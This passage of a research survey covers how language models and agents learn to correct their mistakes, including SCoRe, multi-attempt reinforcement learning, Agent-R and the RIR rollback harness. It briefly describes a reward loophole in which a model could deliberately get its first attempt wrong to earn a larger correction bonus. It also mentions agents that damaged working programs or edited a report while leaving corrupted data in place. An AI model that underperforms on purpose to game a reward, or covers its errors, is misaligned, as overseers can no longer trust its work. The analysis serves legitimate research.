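(A token is a word or part of a word.) The top two models in the table are both built on Qwen2.5-32B and reached similar accuracy, but only the one that had been trained to imitate reasoning text outputs "wait". Their starting scores differ, at least partly because Open-Reasoner-Zero's prompt format works poorly with the base model.

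A model can check its work without writing "wait". *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) describes a replication of R1-Zero in which the model corrected itself in complex ways but never used such human-sounding phrases. Kou and colleagues looked for alternatives such as "hmm", "hold on" and "let me check" and found that none had replaced "wait", but they would have missed checks that took some other form.

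### Does checking make answers right?

Liu and colleagues found that R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, but that answers with reflections were not necessarily more accurate.

In the largest study, *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) trained small open models with GRPO on maths, cryptic crosswords and sliding-block puzzles, and tested them at regular intervals. GPT-4o then read more than a million answers and marked each *shift*, a point where the trained model switched strategies. Only 6.3% of answers contained a shift. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, was right in 2.6% of its answers with a shift, compared with 16.4% of those without.

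This gap is misleading. The published rates imply that about 83% of that model's shifts came from the sliding-block puzzles, which it almost never solved, with or without a shift. On maths alone, accuracy was 14% with a shift and 33% without. After adjusting for which problem the model was solving, the researchers put the difference at about 8 percentage points. Even this difference doesn't show that shifts do harm, because a model is more likely to change its strategy when the current one is failing.

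The reason hardly matters for the emergence argument, however, because GRPO reinforces whatever accompanies success. If shifts usually accompany failure, training should not make them more common. In this study it didn't, and the shifts didn't become more useful later in training either. But the models improved much less than R1-Zero, with the smallest going from 31% to 35% on maths, so a longer run might have produced a different result.

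d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro then forced the issue by asking the model to answer again after a sentence that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." On maths, this raised accuracy from 32% to 41%. Their counts imply that the second pass corrected about 23% of the wrong answers and spoiled about 23% of the right ones. By the rule for reviews in the previous section, equal rates help only a model that starts with fewer than half its answers right.

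Kou and colleagues provide better evidence that "wait" can signal an error. They gave OLMo-3 the beginning of a solution, either correct or with one planted arithmetic error, and recorded whether the model wrote "wait" within two sentences. Before reinforcement learning, it did so after 47% of the faulty beginnings and 20% of the correct ones. Afterwards, it did so after 74% and 25%. The word had become more common in both cases and a slightly better sign of an error. The test didn't measure whether the model then fixed the error.

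Training can also remove the word "Wait". Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 512 correct solutions whose sentences opened with it, until the model wrote the word 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model's accuracy had risen from 41% to 78%, and the word did not appear in three million tokens. Many early answers had hit the length limit and received no reward, which could have penalised wordy habits, but the word almost vanished under a much higher limit too. Gandhi and colleagues had primed their models with habits that help to solve problems, whereas Kou and colleagues may have added little more than a verbal tic, which training removed.

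### Other reasons for longer answers

Liu and colleagues point to GRPO, the training algorithm, as a cause of R1-Zero's growing answers, which researchers often cite as a sign that the model was learning to reflect. In its usual form, GRPO divides each answer's contribution to the training update by the answer's length. A wrong answer of 10,000 tokens then gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets, so training favours long wrong answers. Among right answers, it favours short ones.

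When Liu and colleagues removed the divisions by length and by the standard deviation, answers still grew longer as the reward rose, but they grew less once progress slowed. Wrong answers became substantially shorter. So part of the growth seems to come from learning and part from the formula. The version of GRPO that Guo and colleagues print doesn't show the division by length, so it is unclear how much of R1-Zero's growth the bias explains.

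The timing of the "aha moment" has a similar problem. At step 8,200, Guo and colleagues raised the maximum length of an answer from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and they attribute a jump in both accuracy and length to this change. The surge in "wait" also came after step 8,000, so the longer limit may partly explain what looks like a sudden discovery by the model. It can't be the whole explanation, because the word had appeared before then.

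### Why copying corrections fails

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) presents SCoRe, a method for training a model in intrinsic self-correction. The researchers started with Gemini 1.5 Flash, which was bad at this. It got 52.6% of 500 maths problems right at the first attempt, but only 41.4% after a second prompt told it that there might be an error.

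The obvious remedy is to train the model to imitate good corrections. The researchers tried this in two ways. One used cases in which the model had successfully revised a wrong answer, and the other used artificial cases that paired a wrong answer with a right one to the same problem. They also tried adding examples in which both answers were right, to teach the model when to leave an answer alone. The last two columns below convert the researchers' percentages into numbers of problems.

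| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Answers corrected | Answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 23 | 79 |
| Its own successful revisions | 55.4% | 41.2% | 27 | 98 |
| The same, plus right answers followed by right answers | 53.6% | 54.0% | 13 | 11 |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 27 | 18 |
| The same, plus right answers followed by right answers | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0 | 0 |
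| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 29 | 7 |

Imitation stopped most of the damage in some versions, but it never produced many more corrections. Kumar and colleagues found two causes. One is *distribution shift*, a mismatch between the errors in the training examples, which came from the original model, and the errors the model makes after fine-tuning. During training on the paired answers, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of the original model's attempts but worse at correcting its own.

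The other cause is *behaviour collapse*, in which the model learns to give its best answer first and then repeat it with little or no change. The version that never corrected a wrong answer or spoiled a right one is an extreme example.

Reinforcement learning deals with the mismatch because the model practises on its own current mistakes. But ordinary reinforcement learning on two attempts also failed. When the researchers rewarded a correct second attempt, both attempts improved, but the gap between them didn't grow. A model can get that reward by correcting a bad first answer, or by getting the first answer right and copying it. Both strategies work on the training problems, but only the former teaches the model to correct mistakes.

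### Making correction pay

SCoRe uses two stages of training to discourage the model from copying its first attempt into its second. Stage I rewards a correct second attempt and heavily penalises any change in how the model writes its first. First attempts therefore stay about as flawed as the original model's, and the model can raise its reward only by revising them well. This stage is meant to decouple the two attempts before the main training begins.

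Stage II rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for improvement. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one, the reward for the second attempt becomes

$$r_2 + \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1),$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number, ideally above 1. With $\alpha = 2$, for example, the rewards are:

| First attempt | Second attempt | Reward for the second attempt | Sum for both attempts |
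|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 3 | 3 |
| Right | Right | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | −2 | −1 |

A model still earns some reward for repeating a right answer, but it earns much more for correcting a wrong one and is heavily penalised for changing a right answer to a wrong one. The last column shows a possible loophole, because a model that deliberately got its first attempt wrong and then corrected it would earn more than one that was right twice. The trained model doesn't seem to have done this on maths, since its first-attempt accuracy rose from 52.6% to 60.0%.

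After training, a second attempt at the 500 maths problems raised accuracy by 4.4 points instead of lowering it by 11.2. Almost all of this 15.6-point improvement came from spoiling fewer correct answers, which fell from 79 to 7. The number of wrong answers corrected rose only from 23 to 29, but the trained model had fewer wrong answers to correct, and the share it corrected rose from about 10% to 14.5%.

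In one of its corrections, the model first reduced a problem correctly to finding the remainder of 192 divided by 7, but answered 1. On the second attempt, it simplified the product before multiplying and got the right answer, 3.

On code, the model learned more about fixing its mistakes. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on one set of programming tasks and tested it on another, HumanEval. Training raised the gain from a second attempt from 3.0 points to 12.2. The share of programs that went from wrong to right rose from 7.9% to 15.2%, while the share that went from right to wrong fell from 4.9% to 3.0%. Training the model to imitate paired corrections instead made its second attempts less accurate than its first.

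The researchers also removed parts of the method one at a time, again on maths. Without Stage I, the gain from a second attempt fell from 4.4 points to 2.2, and without the bonus it fell to 2.6. When they rewarded only a single attempt, 61.8% of first answers were correct, slightly better than with SCoRe, but accuracy fell to 59.4% after the model reviewed them. In this experiment, rewarding correct answers did not teach the model to correct its mistakes on request.

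That is consistent with R1-Zero, which reconsidered in the middle of one long answer. The mistake and its correction were part of the same attempt, so the reward for the final answer covered both. SCoRe's model instead had to return to an answer it had already finished.

### A task that allows retries

Changing the task can have a similar effect to changing the reward. Chung, Du and Fu (2025), in *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small Qwen model on 8,000 maths questions and allowed between one and five attempts at each. After a wrong answer, the model received an automatic message that the answer was wrong, with the number of attempts left. A right answer on any attempt scored 1 point, a wrong answer in the correct format scored −0.5, and any other failure scored −1.

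On five maths benchmarks, the model scored 45.6% with one attempt, 52.5% with two and 53.8% with four. An otherwise similar model trained with only one attempt per question scored 42.3%, and a second attempt raised this to 43.2%. The model that had practised retrying therefore corrected about 13% of its wrong answers on the second attempt, compared with less than 2% for the other model.

This setup needed neither a special bonus nor two stages to discourage copying. The model gets another attempt only if its last answer was wrong, so repeating that answer is sure to fail. In SCoRe, the model doesn't know whether its first answer was right, and repeating it is often the best choice.

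The drawback is that the model doesn't learn to notice mistakes. A program with the answer key checks its answers, in testing as well as in training. The program also stops the retries as soon as an answer is right, so the model can't replace a right answer with a wrong one. The results show that a model can learn to make use of being told that it has failed, which is still useful to an agent whose program crashes or whose email bounces. This would not have helped the agent that dropped the wrong column, at least not at step 40, when the command succeeded.

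### Created, amplified or invited

In its strongest sense, the claim that correction "emerged" means that training created a habit the model didn't have. There is very little evidence of this. The best candidate is a model built on Qwen3-4B, the one exception among the 18 runs that Kou and colleagues examined. Its base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens, and after reinforcement learning the model wrote it about 126 times as often. Even here, the base model already used the word, though rarely. The same recipe didn't have this effect on a larger Qwen3 base model.

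Amplification fits R1-Zero better, because its base model already reflected and training made reflection more common. The size of the run also matters, because a small run might never produce a rare habit. Among 5.3 million answers, a habit found in one answer in 10,000 would appear about 500 times even without becoming more frequent, and training could reinforce it each time it appeared in a right answer. Kou and colleagues studied reinforcement learning only on models of at most 32 billion parameters, while DeepSeek's has 671 billion, so their results don't rule out habits that appear only in larger runs. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which compares this kind of training across base models, reports that the training fails when the difficulty of the problems doesn't match what the base model can explore.

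Chung and colleagues used a task whose format encouraged correction. They rewarded correct answers much as DeepSeek had, but a model that had just been told it was wrong could succeed only by trying something else. Designers of such tasks partly teach correction, even if they never write an example of it.

Reward design also determines how heavily a mistake is penalised. Chung and colleagues deliberately didn't reduce the reward for a right answer that took several attempts, because they wanted the model to explore freely in the early ones. This is sensible on a maths problem, where a wrong answer leaves nothing to clean up. An agent that explored as freely on its first attempt at a database migration could lose the table before making a second.

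## Training agents to recover in the middle of long tasks

To recover in the middle of a task, an agent has to repair whatever its mistake changed and keep working well while the record of the mistake is still in its context.

### How errors lead to more errors

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested how a model's earlier errors affect its later work. They gave each model a dictionary that matched five-letter words to numbers. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning, and all but the smallest models almost always got the first turn right. Even so, the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

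The researchers tested whether the errors themselves lowered accuracy by replacing the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varying the share that were wrong, and measuring accuracy at turn 100. Smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1 even after a correct history, so length alone does some harm. But accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Models with over 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect after a correct history but still got worse after a faulty one. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors *self-conditioning* and suggest that it comes from training models to predict likely text, since a wrong total is likely to follow a list of wrong totals.

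Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on didn't show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce a right answer instead of a likely continuation. It may also be that the reasoning from earlier turns is deleted from the context, so the model reasons about each turn afresh. Ordinary models also did better when the researchers kept only the most recent turns in the context, which suggests that the context matters at least as much as training.

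However, this test scores each turn separately. If the total is wrong at turn 50 and the model adds the next number correctly, turn 51 counts as right. A reasoning model can therefore score well by making no new errors, even if it never repairs old ones. In the table migration, such an agent might build the index and rewrite the reports correctly without restoring the column the table had lost.

Sinha and colleagues also read other researchers' notes on failed agent runs, looking for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. They estimate that something like self-conditioning occurred in 20% of failures on GAIA (a set of questions for general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (a text simulation of household chores). These figures are rough because deciding which step of a failed run was wrong is often a matter of judgement.

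The results of an agent's mistakes can also mislead it. In *ProCeedRL*, Gao, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe a "vicious circle" in which a vague search returns irrelevant pages, the pages enter the context, and the next search is worse. When they replaced a commercial search engine with a poorer one, two models answered fewer questions correctly, with a larger drop for the weaker model. This is consistent with the vicious circle, but the experiment doesn't separate that effect from the poorer search engine simply finding fewer of the answers.

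### Why a final score teaches slowly

An outcome reward can teach a model only if some of its attempts succeed. Suppose an agent gets each step right 90% of the time and any error ruins the task:

| Steps in the task | Runs that succeed | Average number of runs per success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 3 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 194 |
| 100 | 0.003% | about 38,000 |

GRPO, the algorithm that trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, compares attempts at the same task. With 16 attempts at the 50-step task, all 16 fail about 92% of the time. When they all fail, they get the same reward, so none is better than average and the model learns nothing from the group.

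Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *h1*, worked out how quickly the signal weakens. Let $q_j$ be the chance that step $j$ is right if all earlier steps were, and $N$ the number of attempts in one training update. The chance of completing $h$ steps is

$$s_h = q_1 q_2 \cdots q_h,$$

and the useful part of the update, relative to its random variation, grows in proportion to $N s_h$. Since $s_h$ shrinks exponentially as the task gets longer, $N$ must grow exponentially to make up for it.

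One remedy is a *curriculum*, which starts with one-step tasks and adds a step only when the model has nearly mastered the previous one. The earlier steps then usually go right, so successes are no longer rare, and the number of attempts needed per update grows only in proportion to the length of the full task. It is also easier to tell which step was wrong, because most failures happen at the newest one.

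Motwani and colleagues tried this on a small Qwen model, using chains of grade-school maths problems where each problem depends on the previous answer. The table shows the model's accuracy on chains of different lengths. The three training methods used the same amount of computation.

| Training | 1 problem | 2 problems | 3 problems | 5 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 3.6% |
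| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 3.9% |
| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 1.5% |
| Curriculum from one to five | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 9.8% |

Training only on chains of five problems didn't improve the model's performance on them, as the theory predicts. Practice on single problems hardly helped either, so carrying a result forward seems to be a separate skill. However, the model used no tools, and the proof assumes that one wrong step ruins the attempt. The proof therefore explains why long tasks are hard to learn from, but doesn't directly cover learning to recover.

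An outcome reward strengthens everything the agent did in a successful run, so if the agent made a mistake and repaired it, the reward strengthens both the mistake and the repair. Training can separate the two only if the agent makes the same mistake in many runs and repairs it in some of them. For this reason, two recent training methods, *LoongReflect* (2026) and *ReflectPO* (2026), add more direct signals.

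Reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks does seem to teach some recovery, though. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) compared a model before and after such training. The researchers gave both versions the same 191 histories containing a failed tool call, about half of them from each version. The trained version corrected the call in its next action in 41.4% of cases, compared with 27.2% for the original. In one example, the trained version removed an argument that the tool didn't support.

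This is better evidence than a higher overall score, because both versions faced identical mistakes. The mistakes were fairly easy to handle, though, since the call had visibly failed and each version only had to correct it, not repair any damage.

### Joining a failed beginning to a good ending

Instead of waiting for recoveries to occur, researchers can construct examples of them. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-R*, did this with Llama-3.1-8B in three simulated environments: WebShop, the science experiments of ScienceWorld, and TextCraft, a text version of crafting in Minecraft. Their method has four steps:

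1. A search program explores many continuations of the same beginning and finds some that score well and some that score badly.
2. The model reads a bad run and picks out the first action that it can recognise as wrong. The program cuts the run after that action.
3. The program adds one of ten handwritten remarks about having made a mistake, followed by the good continuation.
4. The model trains on the remark and the good continuation, but not on producing the bad actions before them.

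The researchers repeated this three times, each time using the newly trained model. Letting the model choose where to cut keeps the examples within its current ability. It also deals with a mismatch that Google DeepMind's SCoRe team had found, in which a model learned to correct errors it no longer made.

After training with Agent-R, the model averaged 70.7 points out of 100 across the three environments. The best alternative, ETO, which trains a model to prefer successful runs to failed ones, scored 65.1. A simpler version of Agent-R, which let the bad run continue to its end before adding the good one, scored 62.4.

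In the more revealing test, Yuan and colleagues took runs in which the original Llama model had scored zero, cut each off at a random step, and had other models continue from there.

| Model | Average score from a fresh start | Average score from a failed beginning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, without extra training | 45.5 | 22.6 |
| Llama with ETO | 65.1 | 13.1 |
| Llama with correction after the whole bad run | 62.4 | 35.7 |
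| Llama with Agent-R | 70.7 | 46.8 |

Scores can't be compared directly between the two columns, because the second contains only tasks that the original model failed, but models can be compared within each column. After ETO training, Llama did much better than GPT-4o from a fresh start but worse than GPT-4o from a failed run. Training a model on which runs are good evidently doesn't teach it how to recover from a bad one.

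With training, the model also placed the first error earlier in a failed run, after about 3 to 5 actions instead of 8 to 12. Yuan and colleagues treat this as faster detection. But a model that had only become more likely to label any action a mistake would produce the same figures, so the evidence would be more convincing if they had checked whether the chosen action was the actual mistake.

A more serious problem with the constructed examples is that the good continuation comes from a run that branched off before the bad actions, so its observations describe a world in which those actions never happened. This may do little harm in a simulated shop, where an agent that has opened the wrong product can search again. But a database migration example built this way would teach the agent that a dropped column comes back once it has admitted the mistake. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) trains on recoveries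 that its developers have verified, and its model scored higher on four tool-use benchmarks than a model of the same size trained with Agent-R.

### Going back to choose again

Another approach returns the environment to the moment before the mistake and lets the model choose again. Ge, Fu and colleagues (2026) developed such a method, which they first called LEAFE, in *Counterfactual Distillation*. They justify the method by arguing that outcome rewards mostly cause *sharpening*, in which a model becomes more likely to do what it could already do but doesn't learn to solve new problems.

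They test this by comparing how often the model succeeds in one attempt with how often it succeeds at least once in 128 attempts. If training only makes the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, the one-attempt rate should rise much more than the 128-attempt rate.

During training, the agent regularly reviews its run, identifies a step that went wrong and writes a short lesson. The program resets the environment and replays the earlier actions to return to that step, where the agent chooses again with the lesson in its context. The researchers then delete the lesson and train the model to make the better choice without it. They start from a model already trained with GRPO and also train it on successful runs so that it doesn't forget them.

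Each cell below gives the success rate in one attempt, then in 128 attempts. The first four rows are for Qwen2.5-7B. The last row is for Qwen2.5-72B on a set of programming contest problems.

| Task | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO, then Counterfactual Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 0.1% / 5.2% | 67.5% / 85.4% | 66.5% / 89.2% |
| ALFWorld | 26.1% / 78.6% | 69.5% / 91.4% | 67.5% / 94.3% |
| ScienceWorld | 7.0% / 47.3% | 27.2% / 57.3% | 27.9% / 62.0% |
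| Sokoban | 6.9% / 43.8% | 58.2% / 68.0% | 64.6% / 78.4% |
| CodeContests | 10.0% / 33.9% | 20.5% / 37.0% | 17.1% / 47.9% |

On the programming problems, GRPO doubled the one-attempt rate and hardly changed the 128-attempt rate, which fits the sharpening argument well. It raised both rates on all four agent tasks, which fits the argument less well. Some of that increase may come from the model getting used to an unfamiliar interface, especially on WebShop, but the increase still goes beyond sharpening.

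The new method always improved the 128-attempt rate, but the one-attempt rate sometimes fell. Which rate matters depends on the job. The 128-attempt rate matters to a programmer who can generate 128 programs and use a good set of tests to find one that passes, while the one-attempt rate matters to a company migrating its live customer table, because it can't try again.

The comparison also favors the new method, which adds training to a model that more GRPO training could still have improved. When Ge and colleagues gave GRPO another 150 steps on Sokoban, its one-attempt rate rose to 70.7%, above the 64.6% in the table. Alternating the two methods raised the rate to 78.7%. So the best-supported conclusion is that this kind of practice complements outcome rewards.

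ProCeedRL, which Gao and colleagues propose as a way to break the vicious circle they describe, intervenes during the run. A model acting as critic scores every action from 0 to 10 after seeing its result. If the score is 3 or lower, the program rewinds the environment and replaces the bad action with a revised one. Half of the training runs work this way, and the agent does the others unaided.

With Qwen3-8B, ProCeedRL beat ordinary reinforcement learning on all five sets of search questions. It scored 29.5% against 23.6% on MuSiQue, which requires combining several facts, and led by about 3 to 4 points on each of the others. Both methods could generate a similar amount of text. On ALFWorld, ProCeedRL led by 6 points in familiar households and 2 in new ones. With a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, it led by about 2 points in familiar households but trailed by about 1 in new ones.

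Rewinding about twice as many steps reduced accuracy on MuSiQue to 19.1%, below that of ordinary reinforcement learning. The extra revisions often replaced adequate actions with worse ones.

Both methods train models to avoid mistakes more than to recover from them. The training example stops just before the mistake and shows the model a better choice, so the model doesn't practise continuing after a mistake has changed its environment. Avoiding mistakes is still very useful when they can't be undone. Ge and colleagues saw their largest one-attempt gain on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck there.

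Being able to go back also helped the agent on ALFWorld. In new households, untrained Qwen3-8B succeeded 47% of the time, and 69% when it acted as its own critic and could rewind its bad steps. After training, without a critic or rewinding, it succeeded 55% of the time with reinforcement learning and 59% with fine-tuning on successful runs, so training kept roughly a third to a half of the gain. Software can provide the rest without any training, as *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* does, if the environment can be restored.

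That condition applies during training too. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that exact replay may be impractical where the environment is unpredictable or keeps a lot of state. Gao and colleagues allow for irreversible actions by having the critic judge them before they take effect. The critic therefore judges without seeing the result, which is often the best evidence that an action was wrong.

### Imitating more of each run

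A model might learn to recover without any of these methods, by imitating a capable agent's long runs, which already contain failed commands and repairs. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, without reinforcement learning, on about 59,000 completed runs in which DeepSeek-V3.2 worked by typing commands into a terminal.

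The four versions of the model were trained on the same runs, but each version used only the first 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens of every run. The 4,000-token version therefore had few examples of the teacher dealing with trouble late in a task.

The researchers gave each version eight attempts at every task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of terminal work.

| Tokens used from each run | 4,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 | 16,000 |
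|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts, all tasks | 78 | 97 | 111 | 110 |
| Successes after a command error | 61 | 72 | 82 | 83 |
| Successes without one | 17 | 25 | 29 | 27 |
| Pass rate on five closely studied tasks | 50% | 70% | 63% | 80% |
| Successes in eight attempts at a build repair | 2 | 3 | 3 | 7 |

The build repair involves an old Fortran program that always fails to build at first, so the rise from two successes to seven is a rise in recoveries. On another task, collecting data from a website, the version with the shortest limit never recovered once it had seen the bug. In some attempts it edited the final report but left the corrupted data file alone. The version with the longest limit succeeded five times, four of them after finding and repairing an error.

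The overall figures are weaker evidence of improved recovery. Successes after an error rose by 36%, but successes without one rose by 59%. The model may simply have become better at terminal work, since a longer limit also gave it more text to learn from. The rise from 50% to 80% represents an increase from 20 to 32 successes in 40 attempts, including some that needed no recovery.

The Fortran result is also fragile, because it depends on which runs the model imitates. Dang and colleagues trained four more models in two stages, first on 8,000 tokens of every run and then on 16,000 tokens of selected runs. Depending on the selection, these models repaired the build in one, four, six or seven of eight attempts, so a model can evidently learn this kind of repair by imitation.

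Longer training also made agents keep working when they should have stopped. On a text-editing task, the 8,000-token version succeeded five times and took 13 steps on average, while the 16,000-token version succeeded three times and took 23. On the website task, the 8,000-token version succeeded in all eight attempts. The 16,000-token version failed some of its attempts there because it noticed a small formatting flaw in a working program it had written and broke the program while fixing the flaw.

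### Starting from another agent's failure

Most benchmarks give an agent a clean environment, so a high score may be weak evidence that the agent can recover from mistakes. *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025), by the agent company Letta, describes a test in which agents start from another model's failed attempt. Letta had GPT-4o mini attempt tasks from Terminal-Bench, then gave stronger models the environment left by each failed run.

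Five models averaged 26.3% on the original benchmark but only 11.2% when they started from the failed states. Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from first place to third, and GPT-5, which had scored only 20.2% from a clean start, moved up to first. Letta concludes that recovery is a separate ability from solving the task.

The fall in the average probably overstates the damage, because Letta excluded the tasks that GPT-4o mini had solved, which were presumably the easier ones. The effect of the context is clearer, since models did best with only the altered environment, worse with a summary of the earlier actions, and worst with the full record. The record hurt these models more than it helped, although knowing what went wrong ought to make the repair easier. The models were also repairing mistakes they hadn't made, which an agent may treat differently from its own.

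*SWE-Residual* (2026) avoids the problem of unequal tasks. It gives five newer models, including GPT-6 Sol, the same programming tasks and varies only whether they start clean or from the state another agent left behind.

Recent agents often recover when they control robots, where mistakes move real or simulated objects. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) tested frontier agents on 12 sets of robot tasks. On average, 55% of successful attempts included at least one failed action. The agents recovered from 38% of failed actions within the next ten actions and from 64% by the end of the attempt.

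Attempts with more failed actions were still less likely to succeed. The agents succeeded in 86% of attempts with no failed actions, 72% of those with one or two, and 49% of those with three or more. Harder tasks produce more failed actions, so the failures themselves may not account for the whole decline.

Varying how much help an agent gets after a mistake can show which part of recovery it finds difficult. *SecondChance* (2026) returns agents to the same state after a mistake and tells them either that an earlier action was wrong, which action it was, or how to proceed. An agent that succeeds only when told which action was wrong has trouble finding mistakes. One that still fails when told how to proceed has trouble carrying out the repair.

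Some mistakes may have no complete repair. SecondChance takes 19 mistakes from BFCL, a benchmark of tool calls, and 18 from τ², which simulates customer service. The researchers had demonstrated a complete recovery for all 19 BFCL mistakes but only four of the τ² ones, and didn't know whether the other 14 could be fully repaired. Where full repair is impossible, they give the agent a plan to disclose the mistake, limit the damage and finish the rest of the task.

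## Returning to an earlier checkpoint

A harness can also help a model recover without further training by saving checkpoints as the model works and restoring one when the run goes wrong. A person or program must decide when to go back, which checkpoint to restore, and what the agent should remember of the steps it took after that checkpoint.

Two earlier methods, both from 2025, focused on when an agent should go back and to which point. GA-Rollback regularly checks the agent's steps so far and goes back when it finds an unreliable one. *Enhancing Web Agents with Explicit Rollback Mechanisms* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents WebRollback, a method for agents that browse websites. After each action, the model judges whether to continue, and if not, it picks an earlier page to return to. With Llama-3.3-70B, this raised the share of tasks completed on the WebVoyager benchmark from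 38% to 44%. The software returns to a page by reloading its address, which doesn't reverse actions such as submitting a form. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that many real actions are harder to reverse, or can't be reversed at all.

### How RIR chooses a checkpoint

*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (September 2026) describes a method called Rollback-Induced Reflection (RIR). Before every action, RIR saves the environment's state and the agent's context. It keeps a separate memory outside the checkpoints, so restoring a checkpoint leaves that memory intact.

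A review can start in two ways. The agent can call a rollback tool and give its reason, which only requests a review and changes nothing in the environment. Otherwise the harness starts a review after a certain number of steps, in case the agent hasn't noticed that it is stuck. The same model that acts as the agent then reads the trajectory under a different prompt and decides whether to continue or go back. It also rates the urgency of the next review, $\rho$, from 0 to 1, and the harness waits

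$$L = L_{\min} + (1-\rho)(L_{\max} - L_{\min})$$

steps before starting it. The experiments used limits of 4 and 8 steps, so an urgency of 1 brings the next review after 4 steps and an urgency of 0 after 8.

The reviewer's prompt lists loops, dead ends and an agent that has stopped learning anything new as reasons to go back. It also states that going back can't correct a false belief. If the memory already contradicts that belief, the agent should carry on and use the memory.

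Once the reviewer has decided to go back, the model narrows the trajectory to a range of checkpoints, from $l$ to $u$, and compares short summaries of them. Its instructions are to choose

$$r = \max\{\, i \in [l,u] : \text{restoring checkpoint } i \text{ removes the cause of the failure} \,\}.$$

This is the latest checkpoint that will do, so it preserves the most work.

### The soap bottle

One of the published runs comes from the simulated households of ALFWorld. DeepSeek-V3 had to put a soap bottle in the toilet:

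| Step | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | Opened three cabinets and found candles, a cloth and a spray bottle |
| 6 | Took the spray bottle from cabinet 3 |
| 7–8 | Went to the toilet and put the spray bottle there |
| 9 | Realised that this was the wrong bottle and requested a rollback |

The reviewer agreed, and the harness restored checkpoint 5, from just before the agent opened cabinet 3. The agent reopened the cabinet, left the spray bottle alone and tried the countertop, where it found the soap bottle. By RIR's rule, checkpoint 6 would have been better, because the cabinet was already open and the spray bottle was still inside. The mistake added only one action, reopening the cabinet.

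RIR's memory has four parts: the task, what the agent has learned about the environment, what earlier attempts achieved, and why the latest attempt failed. It leaves out the agent's current situation because the restored context already describes it.

Without any memory, the agent would have returned to checkpoint 5 with the contents of the first two cabinets still in its context, but nothing about the spray bottle. It could easily have opened cabinet 3, taken the bottle and repeated the mistake.

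An agent can also remember too much. "The spray bottle is on the toilet" was true at step 8 but false after the restore, so an agent that kept this note might have gone to remove a bottle that wasn't there. An agent that drew too broad a lesson, such as that the room contained no soap bottle, might never have looked on the countertop. RIR's prompt therefore prohibits claims about the present and claims that something doesn't exist anywhere.

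The prompt doesn't always prevent bad lessons. In another run, the agent had to put a clean cloth on the countertop, but it began by picking up a hand towel. It could hold only one object, so every later attempt to pick something up failed with the message "Nothing happens." The model attributed the failures to the objects, and its memory eventually held four entries about the agent being unable to interact with the cloth. The early rollbacks returned to a point where the agent was already holding the towel. The fourth returned to the start, when the agent's hand was empty, but it picked up the towel again right away. It used up its 100 steps after nine rollbacks.

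A memory can also be harmless but useless. In a simulated science task, the agent read the same recipe 13 times. The recipe called for mixing paper with red paint, but the agent never tried the command "mix". Instead, it rolled back 14 times and kept recording that it needed the correct name or method for handling the paper.

### What RIR gained

The researchers tested RIR with three models on ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants. The table gives average success rates across the three benchmarks. Reflexion, an older method, restarts a failed task from the beginning with a written lesson from the failed attempt.

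| Model | No recovery method | Reflexion | GA-Rollback | RIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 39.2% | 43.9% | 41.0% | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.9% | 58.1% | 47.7% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 71.9% | 73.5% | 70.0% | 76.5% |

RIR had its largest lead with DeepSeek-V3, where it beat the best alternative, using no recovery method, by 6.57 percentage points. GA-Rollback lowered that model's success rate by 15 points, so a rollback method can do a lot of harm.

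The gains were smallest on GAIA, where Reflexion beat RIR by 52.6% to 50.7% with Qwen3.8-27B. The researchers suggest that, with a limit of 24 steps, RIR had too few left to try again after going back. The limit also favored Reflexion because it applied separately to each of Reflexion's two attempts.

To find out which part of RIR helped, the researchers removed the memory or the rollback and tested the rest on 271 ScienceWorld tasks:

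| Version | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery method | 31.4% | 67.9% | 70.1% |
| Memory only | 34.0% | 70.5% | 75.6% |
| Rollback only | 35.4% | 69.4% | 74.2% |
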